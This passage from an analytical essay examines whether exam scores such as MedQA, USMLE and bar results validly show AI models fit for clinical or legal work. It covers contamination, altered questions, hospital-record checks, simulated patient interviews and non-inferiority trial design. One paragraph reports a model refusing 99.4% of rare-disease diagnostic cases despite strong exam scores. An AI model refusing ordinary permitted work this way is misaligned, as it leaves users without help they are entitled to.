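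The seven-point difference is an uncertain measure of memorisation. A model may guess a question from unusual options without having seen it, or fail to reconstruct one it has seen. Easy questions are probably also easier to reconstruct, which could account for some of the difference. Still, 81% is far above the pass mark, so memorised wording is unlikely to explain most of the models' success.

Results from Mercor, a data vendor, suggest a larger effect on harder questions that involve clinical images. Mercor compared scores on a public benchmark with scores on 200 private questions of its own. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 79.5% to 64.7%, and Gemini 3.7 Flash from 83.5% to 62.7%. Mercor's questions may simply be harder, and a company that sells data has an interest in showing that public tests are inadequate. But Gemini 3.7 Flash also went from scoring above GPT-5.6 Sol to scoring below it. Contamination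 is one possible reason for that change, and a regulator choosing between models would have to rule it out.

### Changing the questions

A model may also have learned the usual patterns of exam questions without memorising any particular question. Researchers test for this by altering a question in a way that shouldn't trouble someone who understands the medicine.

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician checked whether the new option was correct, which left 68 usable questions. They gave both versions of each to six models and asked the models to reason step by step.

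| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85.3–92.6% | 48.5–61.8% | 26.5–36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

All six models did worse, and Bedi and colleagues conclude that when the models appear to reason, they are partly matching familiar patterns. The article's text and table differ on which of the three models in the third row had the largest drop.

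That conclusion needs a comparison with people, and no doctors answered the altered questions. "None of the other answers" is an odd option, and a doctor who had spent years on practice questions might avoid it too. The sample was also small: DeepSeek-R1 got only six fewer questions right, and the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 19 points. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, the two models built to reason at length before answering, had the smallest drops. Most leading models now work this way, so the weakness may have shrunk since the test in spring 2025.

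*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) tested models on exam questions altered so that some had no correct option and the right response was to abstain. Accuracy dropped substantially for every model except Med-Phi, a small medical model.

Nananukul and Kejriwal made a simpler change when they tested 2026 models. They removed the answer options and asked each model to answer in its own words. Average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 82% to 51%. Every model lost at least about 24 percentage points, and the two that Google had trained specially for medicine lost the most, 38 and 40 points.

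Some of this fall is probably due to the questions. "Which of the following is the most likely cause?" may have several defensible answers when the options are removed, and the judge accepted only answers equivalent to the official one. The human expert scores cited for comparison come from multiple-choice tests, so it isn't clear how far doctors' scores would fall without the options. The result is still a reason not to treat a 95% score on MedQA as the chance that a model will diagnose a patient correctly, since it would have to produce the diagnosis without a list to choose from.

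Correct answers can also come with wrong reasons. In *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), researchers gave four open models questions from Spain's entrance exam for specialist training and asked them to explain why they judged each option right or wrong. They found wrong reasons in 38% of the correct answers from Qwen3-8B, the smallest of the four, and in 13% to 19% of those from the others. The models' stated confidence did not indicate which correct answers had wrong reasons. Having to give reasons also changed the models' answers and lowered Gemma-3-27B's accuracy from 77% to 62%.

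### Abilities that come together in people

Suppose a regulator has dealt with all of this and a model has scored 95% on new, secret questions. If the examiners drew those questions at random from a large bank, the model would also get about 95% of the rest of the bank right. This follows from sampling theory and applies to any candidate, human or not.

A licensing authority uses a graduate's written answers, with some help from other evidence, to conclude that the graduate can also take a patient's history, notice when someone is getting worse and recognise a case that needs a specialist. This works because human abilities tend to go together. Someone who knows how to treat kidney failure usually learned it during years of training that taught many other things too, and a student who is weak in one part of medicine is often weak in others. The dominant factor that NCBE found in its bar exam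 trial is evidence that law graduates' abilities also go together.

When examiners decide what to leave out, they also rely on the abilities that human candidates share. A question that every candidate gets right doesn't help separate them, so there is little reason to ask it. No licensing exam checks whether a doctor can tell that two pages in a file belong to different patients, and this omission is harmless when all the candidates are medical graduates.

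A language model learned medicine mostly from text, so there is no general reason to expect its abilities to occur together as they do in people. Yaneva and colleagues found an early sign of this when they compared which questions were hard for ChatGPT and which were hard for medical students. The correlation was about 0.2 for Steps 1 and 2 CK and 0.03 for Step 3, where 0 means no relationship. So in 2023, a model's correct answer to a question that students found hard was little assurance that it could answer one they found easy.

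A single model's performance can vary drastically between tasks. The version of DeepSeek in the Lebanese test could not process images and got none of the 23 image questions right, but its text answers were strong enough to bring its total to 72%, above the approximate pass mark. Okonkwo and colleagues gave Claude Fable 5 a set of 1,122 rare disease cases, each a list of symptoms, and it refused 99.4% of them. The older Claude Opus 4.8 refused none and put the right disease first in 27% of cases. Fable 5 scored 96.6% on the licensing questions it answered, which would have given an examiner no reason to expect so many refusals.

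An AI model can also be good at one skill and bad at a closely related one. Technology Networks' *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a test of 21 models on clinical cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time when they had all the relevant information, but they did consistently badly at the earlier step of listing the diagnoses worth investigating. A doctor who reached the final diagnosis that reliably would normally be competent at listing the possibilities too, since doctors usually reach a diagnosis by narrowing down such a list.

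A model's scores on different medical tests do go together to some extent. In the tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, the four best models on MedQA were also the four best on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and on a set of newer clinical cases. The pattern did not hold on a fourth benchmark, where models judge whether the summary of a medical study supports an answer to the study's question. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 94% on MedQA but 76% on this benchmark, while Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, scored 67% on MedQA and 78% on this benchmark. Disputed answers in the benchmark may account for some of this, but a regulator still has to check whether a high score on one medical test carries over to another.

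The pass mark also depends on abilities that the exam doesn't test. The panels that advise on the USMLE's pass mark have new doctors in mind, who have completed the rest of a medical education. The pass mark of 218 on Step 2 CK is therefore a judgement about when a graduate is probably ready. A model that scores 218 has matched that graduate's answers but lacks the other abilities that the panels took for granted. The implications step therefore fails even if the model's score is perfectly accurate.

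### Checking exam answers against hospital records

Researchers can test whether exam scores predict a model's performance at work. This is easier than with people because a model that fails the exam can still be given cases to try. Alaa and colleagues tested this for MedQA. They define construct validity as how accurately a test represents the concept it is meant to measure, and they compare a benchmark to a questionnaire for depression. Psychologists can't observe depression directly, so they check whether the questionnaire agrees with psychiatrists' diagnoses and covers all the main symptoms. For MedQA, the concept is medical knowledge, and a model that has it should be able to use it on real patients.

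The researchers took the correct answer to each exam question, usually a drug or a diagnosis, and searched the records of a large academic medical centre for ten patients whose doctors had recorded the same drug or diagnosis in their assessment and plan. Each question therefore had ten real cases that called for the same knowledge. The researchers tested seven models on both the exam questions and the real cases.

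| Model | MedQA questions right | Hospital cases right | Hospital cases right when the matching MedQA answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLLama | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 49% |
| Chimera Llama | 60% | 45% | 48% |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 49% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% |

Every model did worse on the hospital cases than on the exam questions, and the ranking changed. Llama 3 went from second from last on the exam questions to first on the hospital cases, while GPT-4 fell from second place to second from last. Alaa and colleagues call the correlation between the two sets of scores modest, but it is close to zero when calculated from the seven pairs in the table.

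The last column is their main measure. If MedQA were a perfect predictor, a model that got an exam question right would also get the matching cases right, and the column would show 100%. They argue that the figures are barely better than each model's overall accuracy on hospital cases. This is true of GPT-4, at 29% against 28%, but the exam was a better predictor for some of the other models. If all questions count equally, Biomerge's figures imply that it got 49% of cases right where it had answered the exam question correctly and only about 19% where it had not. A right answer on the exam was some evidence that this model could use the same knowledge on a patient, but the exam was much worse at showing which model would do best.

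In a comparison with hospital notes, MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment. Its case descriptions mention far fewer medical concepts than real notes, because question writers leave out details that don't matter to the answer. Real notes contain many such details, and earlier research had found that irrelevant information distracts language models. Accuracy on MedQA also fell as the number of answer options rose, which fits the later finding that models rely on the options.

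Alaa and colleagues present these experiments as a demonstration of a method. The records came from one hospital, and two patients who need the same drug may have little else in common. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital cases, so its low score may partly reflect refusals. All seven models are old, and newer ones would probably do better on both tests. The experiment is worth repeating with current models, because models that all score about 95% on the exam could still differ widely on the hospital cases.

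The problem extends beyond medicine. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) summarises a review by Bean and colleagues (2025) of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half either used a contested definition of the ability they were meant to measure or did not define it. Slightly fewer than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it. Licensing exams have a stronger basis because exam bodies survey practitioners and study their questions for years, but that work only established what the answers mean when a person gives them.

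### GPT-4 and the 90th percentile

In March 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, a score it placed around the top 10% of test takers. Forbes reported in a headline that GPT-4 had beaten 90% of lawyers trying to pass the bar, which Branford and Kraft cite as an example of how journalists spread such scores.

In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez disputed GPT-4's percentile, which appeared to be based on people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and these repeat candidates score lower than candidates in general. Martínez used the same score of 298 but compared it with other groups of candidates.

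| Comparison group | GPT-4's percentile overall | Percentile on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | – |
| July candidates in Illinois | about 68th | about 48th |
| First-time candidates | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The natural comparison for a claim about lawyers is people who passed the bar exam. Compared with them, GPT-4 scored about average overall and poorly on the essays, the part of the exam closest to legal work. Martínez also questioned how the essays had been marked.

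GPT-4's bar exam score of 298 is well above the 270 that Texas and Pennsylvania require, so it passed regardless of how other people did. A minimum standard is therefore easier to apply than a comparison with humans, since anyone who claims that a model is better than most lawyers has to say which lawyers. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the same choice of comparison group arises whenever a company reports that a new model outperforms professionals.

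### What the score is still good for

Defenders of exams for AI can accept most of these criticisms. Doctors have to pass an exam and also meet several other requirements, and a pass could likewise be necessary but not sufficient for a model. Failure would still be informative, because a model that doesn't know which drugs are dangerous in kidney failure shouldn't be choosing drugs for patients, whatever its other strengths.

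This is a reasonable position, but the exam now excludes very few models. All 14 models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored above 60% on MedQA, including Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. A regulator could raise the pass mark or use harder questions. On a set of specialist-level questions, the four models that Okonkwo and colleagues tested scored only between 50% and 66%. Harder questions would separate the models again, but they would still test only the ability to answer questions. Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted by Roig, state the general objection: "It's not like a lawyer's job is to answer bar exam questions all day."

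A pass is also not necessary for every kind of medical AI. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) gives the example of software that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The disease has visible signs, and researchers have checked the software against the judgement of eye specialists. Such software would fail the USMLE but could still detect the disease well. An exam in general medicine is a sensible requirement only for a system whose maker claims it has general medical knowledge.

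The score remains useful for choosing among weaker models. Hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company need a model they can run themselves, and the smaller models that Nananukul and Kejriwal tested scored from 67% to 94% on MedQA. Results by topic can reveal gaps, such as in biostatistics and research ethics, where ChatGPT did worst in 2023. A developer can also rerun the exam after an update to check whether the model has lost knowledge.

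Mukundan and colleagues propose that an institution relying on an AI system be required to state the exact claim it is making, the evidence for it, the uses that the evidence permits, and what would happen if the evidence fell short. For a MedQA score, the claim might be that the model picks the right option in most licensing-style questions. That would be enough to justify using the model as a study aid for medical students who have the answer key, and to justify the expense of testing it on clinical work.

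## From exam answers to work with patients

A typical licensing question gives a patient's age, symptoms, relevant history and test results in one paragraph. In a clinic, someone has to gather those facts. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patient who types "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning". The patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, so the vomiting may be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency. A doctor who knows how to treat ketoacidosis can help only after asking a question that reveals the missed injection. The doctor must then notice what other information is missing, persuade the patient not to try to sleep it off, and recognise that the patient needs hospital care.

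Much of diagnosis depends on taking the patient's history. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. If nobody has asked what medication a patient takes, advice that depends on the answer has no basis, and Mukundan and colleagues point out that an articulate explanation can't make up for the omission.

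Medical educators often describe clinical competence using Miller's pyramid, which has four levels: knowing, knowing how, showing how and doing. Alaa and colleagues suggest using the pyramid to check what a medical benchmark covers. Written exams test the lower two levels. To test the third, medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which students rotate through timed stations, many with an actor playing a patient, and examiners mark what they do. Actors present the same case to every student, and having many stations makes the result depend less on any one patient. The NBME's early attempt to examine students with real patients failed because the results depended too much on the particular patient. Residency covers the top level, doing.

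The USMLE had its own exam with actors playing patients, Step 2 Clinical Skills, until 2020. US licensing now relies on medical schools and residencies to check clinical skills, and a model goes through neither.

### The same cases as a conversation

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, measured how much a model's accuracy drops when it has to ask for the facts. They used 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. In their method, CRAFT-MD, an AI model plays the patient and answers questions about the written case in everyday language. The model under test asks questions until it gives a diagnosis. When there are no answer options, another AI model compares that diagnosis with the correct one.

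The researchers also tried giving the tested model either just the patient's opening description or a one-paragraph summary of everything that had come out in the conversation.

| What GPT-4 had to work with | Correct with four options | Correct without options |
|---|---|---|
| The full written case | 82.0% | 48.6% |
| A conversation with the simulated patient | 62.7% | 26.4% |
| A summary of that conversation | 66.9% | 27.2% |
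| The patient's opening description only | 52.0% | 13.3% |

With answer options to choose from, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points lower when it had to hold a conversation. Giving it a summary of the conversation recovered only four of those points, so most of the loss was due to facts that never came up, and little to trouble following a long exchange. The other three models in this comparison also did worse in conversation.

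Dermatologists diagnosed the written skin cases correctly 86% of the time with answer options and 87% without. This small comparison suggests that doctors don't depend on the list of options the way models do. But the dermatologists did not interview the simulated patients, so nobody knows how much less accurate they would have been in conversation.

Patients also could not have supplied some of the missing facts. Sangwon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation*, applied the method to 218 neurosurgery questions without images, 73% of which included findings from examinations or tests. Without answer options, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78.4% on the written cases to 30.3% in conversation with the simulated patient. When the researchers added a second AI agent that supplied examination findings, scan reports and laboratory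 results on request, accuracy rose to 61.8%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. CRAFT-MD's conversation scores therefore probably understate how well the models interviewed patients.

Ten neurosurgery residents who used the same system scored 70% on a handful of questions without answer options, compared with 28% for GPT-4o, and needed fewer exchanges. With options, the residents and the model did about equally well. GPT-4 and GPT-4o are both long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, even though the neurosurgery paper appeared in March 2026.

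### When members of the public use a model

Unlike real people, the simulated patient in CRAFT-MD answers almost every question accurately. A University of Oxford team led by Andrew Bean tested language models with 1,298 members of the public and ten medical scenarios. Some participants used a model to work out what might be wrong and what to do about it, while a control group used whatever resources they normally would.

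Hua and colleagues report that the models, tested alone, identified the right condition in 94.9% of scenarios, while people using the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5%. The control group, who did not have a model, identified the condition more often than the people who did, according to Mukundan and colleagues, and the groups did not differ significantly in choosing the right course of action.

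The Oxford team found several reasons. Users left out relevant information and did not consistently follow good recommendations, and the models misinterpreted some of what users wrote. A doctor's job includes asking a vague patient for more detail and checking that the patient has understood, and an OSCE examiner would mark down a student who failed to do either. A developer might fairly object that a model isn't to blame for what its users leave out or ignore, but if the model is to see patients alone, the score that people reach with its help is closer to what a licence would have to certify than the score it reaches by itself.

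The participants worked through scenarios and were not ill themselves, and the models dated from 2024. A newer model that asked better questions could reduce the first problem, but it would do less for patients who read good advice and don't act on it.

### What current assistants ask first

On 28 July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They wrote four cases in which a patient opens with a vague and often misspelled message and reveals the danger over later messages. In nine of the 12 first replies, the model gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions.

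All three models treated the vomiting patient as a case of food poisoning or dehydration, and their replies included no questions about chronic illness or regular medication. Once the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, all three identified possible ketoacidosis and urged faster action. An exam question that mentioned the insulin would not have revealed their failure to gather this information, because they could interpret it once it was supplied.

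Hua and colleagues then gave the models a short general instruction to ask about urgency before advising. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies began with self-care, but only one model asked the vomiting patient about existing conditions. The researchers also ran conversations in which a simulated patient disclosed medical facts only when asked. Diabetes came up in one of three conversations without the instruction and in none of three with it.

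The models were usually cautious by the end. Even without the instruction, they corrected eight of nine dangerous plans. In the ninth case, a 60-year-old with stomach pain wrote "im foing to drink and sleep", and the model assumed that he meant water and recommended small sips. With four cases and one run of each, the experiment can't show how common such failures are, and no doctors answered the same messages for comparison.

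### Replies marked against physicians' criteria

HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, gives a model thousands of health conversations and grades its replies. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each conversation comes with a rubric, a list of criteria worth positive or negative points. A criterion might be that the reply tells the patient to go to hospital. A human or AI grader decides whether the reply meets each criterion.

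The latest scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), as corrected in September.

| Version of the benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

The same model scores 37 on one version and 96 on another, so none of these scores can serve as a pass mark by itself. OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is close to a "noise ceiling", beyond which higher scores would mean little. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, dropped it because eight models scored almost the same on it.

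Models' scores still differ on HealthBench Professional, which consists of 525 cases built on questions from clinicians. The ten models that ranked highest in *InclusionMed* all scored better on the benchmark's patient communication tasks than on its clinical decision tasks. This result doesn't support the common view that AI systems are strong in medical knowledge and lack only bedside manner, although the communication tasks may be easier.

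Longer replies tend to score higher because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI therefore adjusts for length, deducting 1.47 points on HealthBench Professional for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. This lowered GPT-5.5's score from 57.2 to 51.8.

An average score also doesn't show how often a model gives dangerous advice. Mukundan and colleagues cite a physician-led study in which Draelos and colleagues tested four public chatbots on 222 patient questions. Depending on the chatbot, 5% to 13% of the replies could have harmed someone who acted on them.

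On HealthBench Professional, a model writes only the next reply in a conversation, so the test doesn't show whether the model could manage a whole consultation. PhysicianBench, another benchmark in *InclusionMed*, is closer to clinical work. A model receives instructions about a patient, searches a simulated health record, carries out the necessary actions and documents them. *InclusionMed* ranked 22 models separately on reasoning and on carrying out clinical, administrative and computational tasks. GPT-6 Luna came eighth on reasoning and twentieth on tasks.

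### Real patients, with a doctor watching

Google researchers and a Boston hospital have tested a medical chatbot on patients with real complaints. The system, AMIE, takes a history by text chat and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) recruited 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a primary care clinic. Each patient chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit while a physician watched live, ready to stop the chat if it might cause harm.

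The physicians never had to stop any of the 100 chats for safety, though the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. AMIE may have made mistakes that didn't lead to a stop, because the physicians talked to each patient afterwards and corrected any mistakes then.

AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis, taken from the patient's record eight weeks later, in 90% of cases, and had it among the top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know which work was AMIE's and which was the doctors' found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses, but they rated the doctors' treatment plans more practical and more cost-effective.

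The doctors had received AMIE's transcript and list of diagnoses before the visit. This may have improved their own diagnoses and may have influenced the final diagnosis that the researchers used to score AMIE. The study excluded mental health complaints and known pregnancies, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, so the study provides little evidence on whether AMIE would recognise a patient who needs an ambulance.

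The gap between knowing the answer and getting the facts from a patient seems to have narrowed most for systems designed to take histories. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training, but its prompts made it track which facts were missing and check its understanding with the patient before suggesting diagnoses. The general assistants that Hua and colleagues tested were newer but still tended to give advice first. The gains on HealthBench Professional don't show whether members of the public would now do better than they did in the Oxford study, because its questions come from clinicians, who know which facts matter.

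### What a practical exam would contain

A practical exam for AI could borrow the stations of an OSCE. Hua and colleagues score four abilities that these stations could test: getting the facts that matter, correcting a patient's dangerous plan or false assumption, choosing the right level of care, and leaving a summary that a clinician can use. They score each separately because success at one doesn't imply success at another. Other stations could use a simulated health record, as PhysicianBench does.

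The main weakness of stations is coverage, since a model without a medical education would need far more of them than a graduate to support the same conclusion. The result would also apply only to the product as tested. A short instruction changed the first replies so much in July 2026 that examiners would have to test a product with the instructions it has when patients use it, and repeat the exam when those instructions change.

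AI models could play the patients with far less human work. Johri and colleagues estimate that 10,000 conversations take two or three days by computer, plus about 16 hours of expert review. People would need about 500 hours to play the patients and 650 to evaluate the conversations. That is a lot of work for a research group but a modest amount for a national exam body, which could afford at least some human actors.

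It would probably need them, because simulated patients can be unrealistic. In the neurosurgery study, 11% of cases had a patient who talked despite a condition that suggested they couldn't. CRAFT-MD's simulated patient sometimes denied symptoms that the written case didn't mention, which could mislead a model that had asked a sensible question. This patient was also more reliable than most people, answering correctly more than 99.9% of the time when the written case contained the answer. *MedPI* (2026) uses AI patients that become confused by jargon, grow anxious when the doctor is brusque and hold back facts until they trust the doctor. GPT-5 did comparatively well with them but still fell far below what the study's researchers thought safe deployment would require. Such patients are an improvement, but someone still has to check that they behave like real ones.

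The exam would also have to test when a model refers patients to someone else. In a study that Hua and colleagues cite, ChatGPT Health recommended seeking care within a day or two in more than half of the cases that needed an emergency department. In borderline cases, it also tended to recommend less urgent care when family or friends played down the symptoms. Stations should therefore include relatives who play down symptoms. They should also include harmless complaints, or a model could pass by sending everyone to hospital.

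Referral tests are difficult to run because they need many cases. A model that misses one emergency in 100 has a 37% chance of completing 100 emergency stations without a miss. To show with 95% confidence that a model's miss rate is below 1%, examiners would need to run about 300 emergency stations and see no misses. Running that many is feasible with AI patients but very expensive with actors.

Grading thousands of conversations would probably require AI graders too. In CRAFT-MD, the AI grader agreed with medical experts 93% of the time, but it only had to decide whether two names meant the same disease. Judging whether a reply has left out something important is harder. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compares AI judges with clinicians on individual omissions and warns that the two can reach the same verdict for different reasons. An AI grader could therefore agree with doctors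 on most test cases and still miss an important omission in a new one.

Patients' ratings cannot replace physicians' ratings. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians gave three chatbots' answers quite different ratings for accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. Physicians would at least have to check a sample of the AI grader's decisions and every result near the pass mark. Physicians also disagree with one another, and Johri and colleagues needed a third dermatologist to settle disputes between the other two.

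If the pass rule added up points, as HealthBench does, it would be compensatory, like the bar exam's, and a model could earn points for kindness while telling someone with ketoacidosis to rest. PhysicianBench avoids this by counting a case as a success only if the model passes every checkpoint, about seven per case. This is severe, because a model that passed each of seven checkpoints 90% of the time would complete only about 48% of cases if its errors were independent, and many of its failures might be trivial. A fairer rule would fail a model outright for a short list of dangerous errors and add up points for the rest. Physicians would then have to agree on the list and on how many such errors to tolerate across hundreds of stations.

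A model that passed could move to supervised work with real patients, as a new doctor does in residency. In the Boston study, a physician watched every chat from start to finish, which protects patients but doesn't save doctors time. Supervisors could watch fewer chats as evidence accumulated, but they would catch fewer of the rare errors that supervision is meant to find.

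## Certifying against human performance instead of a floor

An examiner of an AI system has to decide how many errors are too many. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, asking whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for an algorithm that detects sepsis. Anderson answered that we don't know. A comparative standard bases the required accuracy on how well clinicians do the same job.

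A system meets a comparative standard if its error rate on a defined set of cases exceeds the comparator's by less than an agreed margin. The regulator has to fix the cases, the meaning of "error", the comparator and the margin in advance. People most often leave out the comparator. The Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for US states, makes a full licence depend on performance that "meets or exceeds human benchmarks", but its definitions section does not define "human benchmarks". Britain's law on automated vehicles is more specific, since its comparator is a careful and competent human driver.

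### Choosing the comparator

Suppose an AI system gives seriously wrong advice in 6% of cases and the regulator allows a margin of one percentage point. The error rates in this table are invented, but their order is plausible.

| Comparator | Comparator's error rate | Result for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Barely competent practitioner | 10% | Passes easily |
| Average practitioner | 5.5% | Passes because of the margin |
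| Best practitioners | 2% | Fails |
| Average practitioner using AI | 4% | Fails |
| No clinician available | 30% | Passes easily |

Exam judges set a pass mark by imagining a barely competent practitioner. A regulator can't easily recruit such people for a trial, because nobody has identified them. The nearest substitute is a group of licence holders who only just passed their exams. Comparing an AI system with them still applies a floor standard, but one based on measured performance instead of the judges' estimates.

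Requiring software to match the average practitioner holds it to a higher standard than the law sets for people, since roughly half of all practitioners are worse than average. The standard also depends on which practitioners are sampled. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of physicians' and AI models' advice on clinical consultations, recruited 101 qualified generalist physicians through social media and the mailing lists of academic medical centres. Half of them worked at academic centres, and only 14 were in private practice. A model that matched these volunteers might do better or worse than the doctors in a given town.

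Comparing an AI with the best practitioners is difficult because some practitioners look best by luck. If 100 doctors all have a true error rate of 5% and each handles 50 cases, about eight of them will make no errors. A researcher who took those eight as "the best" would be holding the AI to a standard that those doctors probably wouldn't meet on their next 50 cases.

Researchers can also measure doctors who use AI. *First, do NOHARM* had each physician work on some cases with AI help and others without, in random order, so it compared the same people in both conditions. It also compared answers by whether the physician had actually used the AI, but treated that result as exploratory because better doctors may use AI differently and physicians may turn to it on harder cases. Doctors who work without AI may soon be found only in experiments. Of the 101 physicians in the study, 82 reported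 using AI at least sometimes, although volunteers for an AI study are probably keener on it than most doctors.

The remaining comparison is with the care a patient would otherwise get. For someone who can't see a doctor for three weeks, this might be a pharmacist, a search engine, a relative's advice or waiting. A competent system isn't necessarily better than these alternatives. In the Oxford study, members of the public who used their normal resources identified the condition more often than those who had a language model.

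Some studies compare AI systems only with each other. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports on a study offered to 5,960 adults through the Google Health App. To prepare for a medical appointment, participants used either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions of a purpose-built system. Clinicians rated safety similarly high in all groups, but they rated the purpose-built system's conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient's health. Its users were also more likely to feel prepared. These results are useful for deciding which chatbot to offer, but a licensing authority would also need to know how patients fare with a phone call from a nurse before the visit, or with no call at all.

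### Non-inferiority and its margin

An ordinary trial tests for a difference between two treatments. If it finds none, the treatments may be equally good, or the trial may have been too small to detect a real difference. A company that wanted its AI declared "as good as doctors" could exploit this by testing it on 20 patients and reporting no significant difference.

In a non-inferiority trial, researchers start from the assumption that the new option is worse than the existing one by at least the margin, and reject it only if the data are hard to reconcile with it. They calculate a confidence interval for the difference in error rates and check whether the whole interval lies below the margin. With a margin of one point, an interval from 0.6 points better to 0.7 points worse is a pass. An interval from 3 points better to 2 points worse is a failure, even though the AI did better on average,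 because the trial hasn't ruled out an unacceptable loss.

The number of cases depends mainly on the margin. Suppose doctors make an error in 5% of cases, the AI is truly just as good, and the margin is one percentage point. The researchers accept a 5% chance of passing a system that is worse by the full margin, and they want an 80% chance of passing one that is equally good. These choices correspond to the values 1.645 and 0.842 on the bell curve. The number of cases in each arm, meaning each of the two groups, is then

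(1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 0.01² ≈ 5,900.

| Doctors' error rate | Margin, in percentage points | Cases per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2 | about 1,500 |
| 5% | 1 | about 5,900 |
| 5% | 0.5 | about 23,500 |
| 0.1% | 0.05 | about 49,000 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of cases the trial needs. A system that is clearly better than doctors needs fewer cases, because its true error rate is further from the limit. If the AI made errors in 4% of cases and doctors in 5%, about 1,300 cases per arm would be enough.

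For work such as reading scans, the AI and the doctors can judge the same cases, so the test needs even fewer of them. About 5,900 cases in total are enough if the AI and the doctors make errors independently, and about 3,100 if half of the cases that one gets wrong are also ones the other gets wrong. They can't share cases when the work is treating patients, because nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point.

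Rare harms are a much bigger problem because, as with the emergency stations in a practical exam, a clean record sets only an upper limit on the error rate. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000. If doctors make such an error once in 10,000 cases, the AI could be several times worse and still have a clean record. Establishing a rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a serious error. A pilot of ordinary size can't show whether an AI doctor kills fewer people than a human one, so regulators would have to rely on simulated cases before licensing and monitoring afterwards.

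Someone also has to defend the margin, which is as much a matter of judgement as a pass mark. A margin of one percentage point permits up to 10,000 additional errors over a million consultations. If doctors make errors in 5% of cases, that is up to a fifth more than they make now. Allowing a margin makes sense only if the regulator can name what patients get in return, such as a shorter wait or a visit they could not otherwise afford.

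Carelessness in a trial of this kind tends to help the new option pass, the reverse of its effect in an ordinary trial. If the AI is two points worse but doctors quietly treat 30% of its patients, the measured difference shrinks to about 1.4 points. Easy cases also shrink the difference, because everyone gets them right. Leaving out patients who couldn't use the system can also make it look better than it is. In the Boston clinic study of the chatbot AMIE, Brodeur and colleagues report that roughly 7% of enrolled patients couldn't complete the study because of device problems, and that many others needed considerable help to start. A trial meant to support a licence would have to count those patients, since a clinic that replaced its reception desk with AMIE would still have to treat them.

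### The Swedish mammography trial

In the largest trial here, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two forms of breast screening between April 2021 and December 2022. In the standard form, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, AI software determined whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and marked suspicious areas for them.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*. These are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled one. Their rate is a better measure than the number of cancers found, because a screening programme can find more by picking up slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble. Under the margin the researchers had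 set, the AI-supported group could have up to 20% more interval cancers than the standard group and still count as non-inferior.

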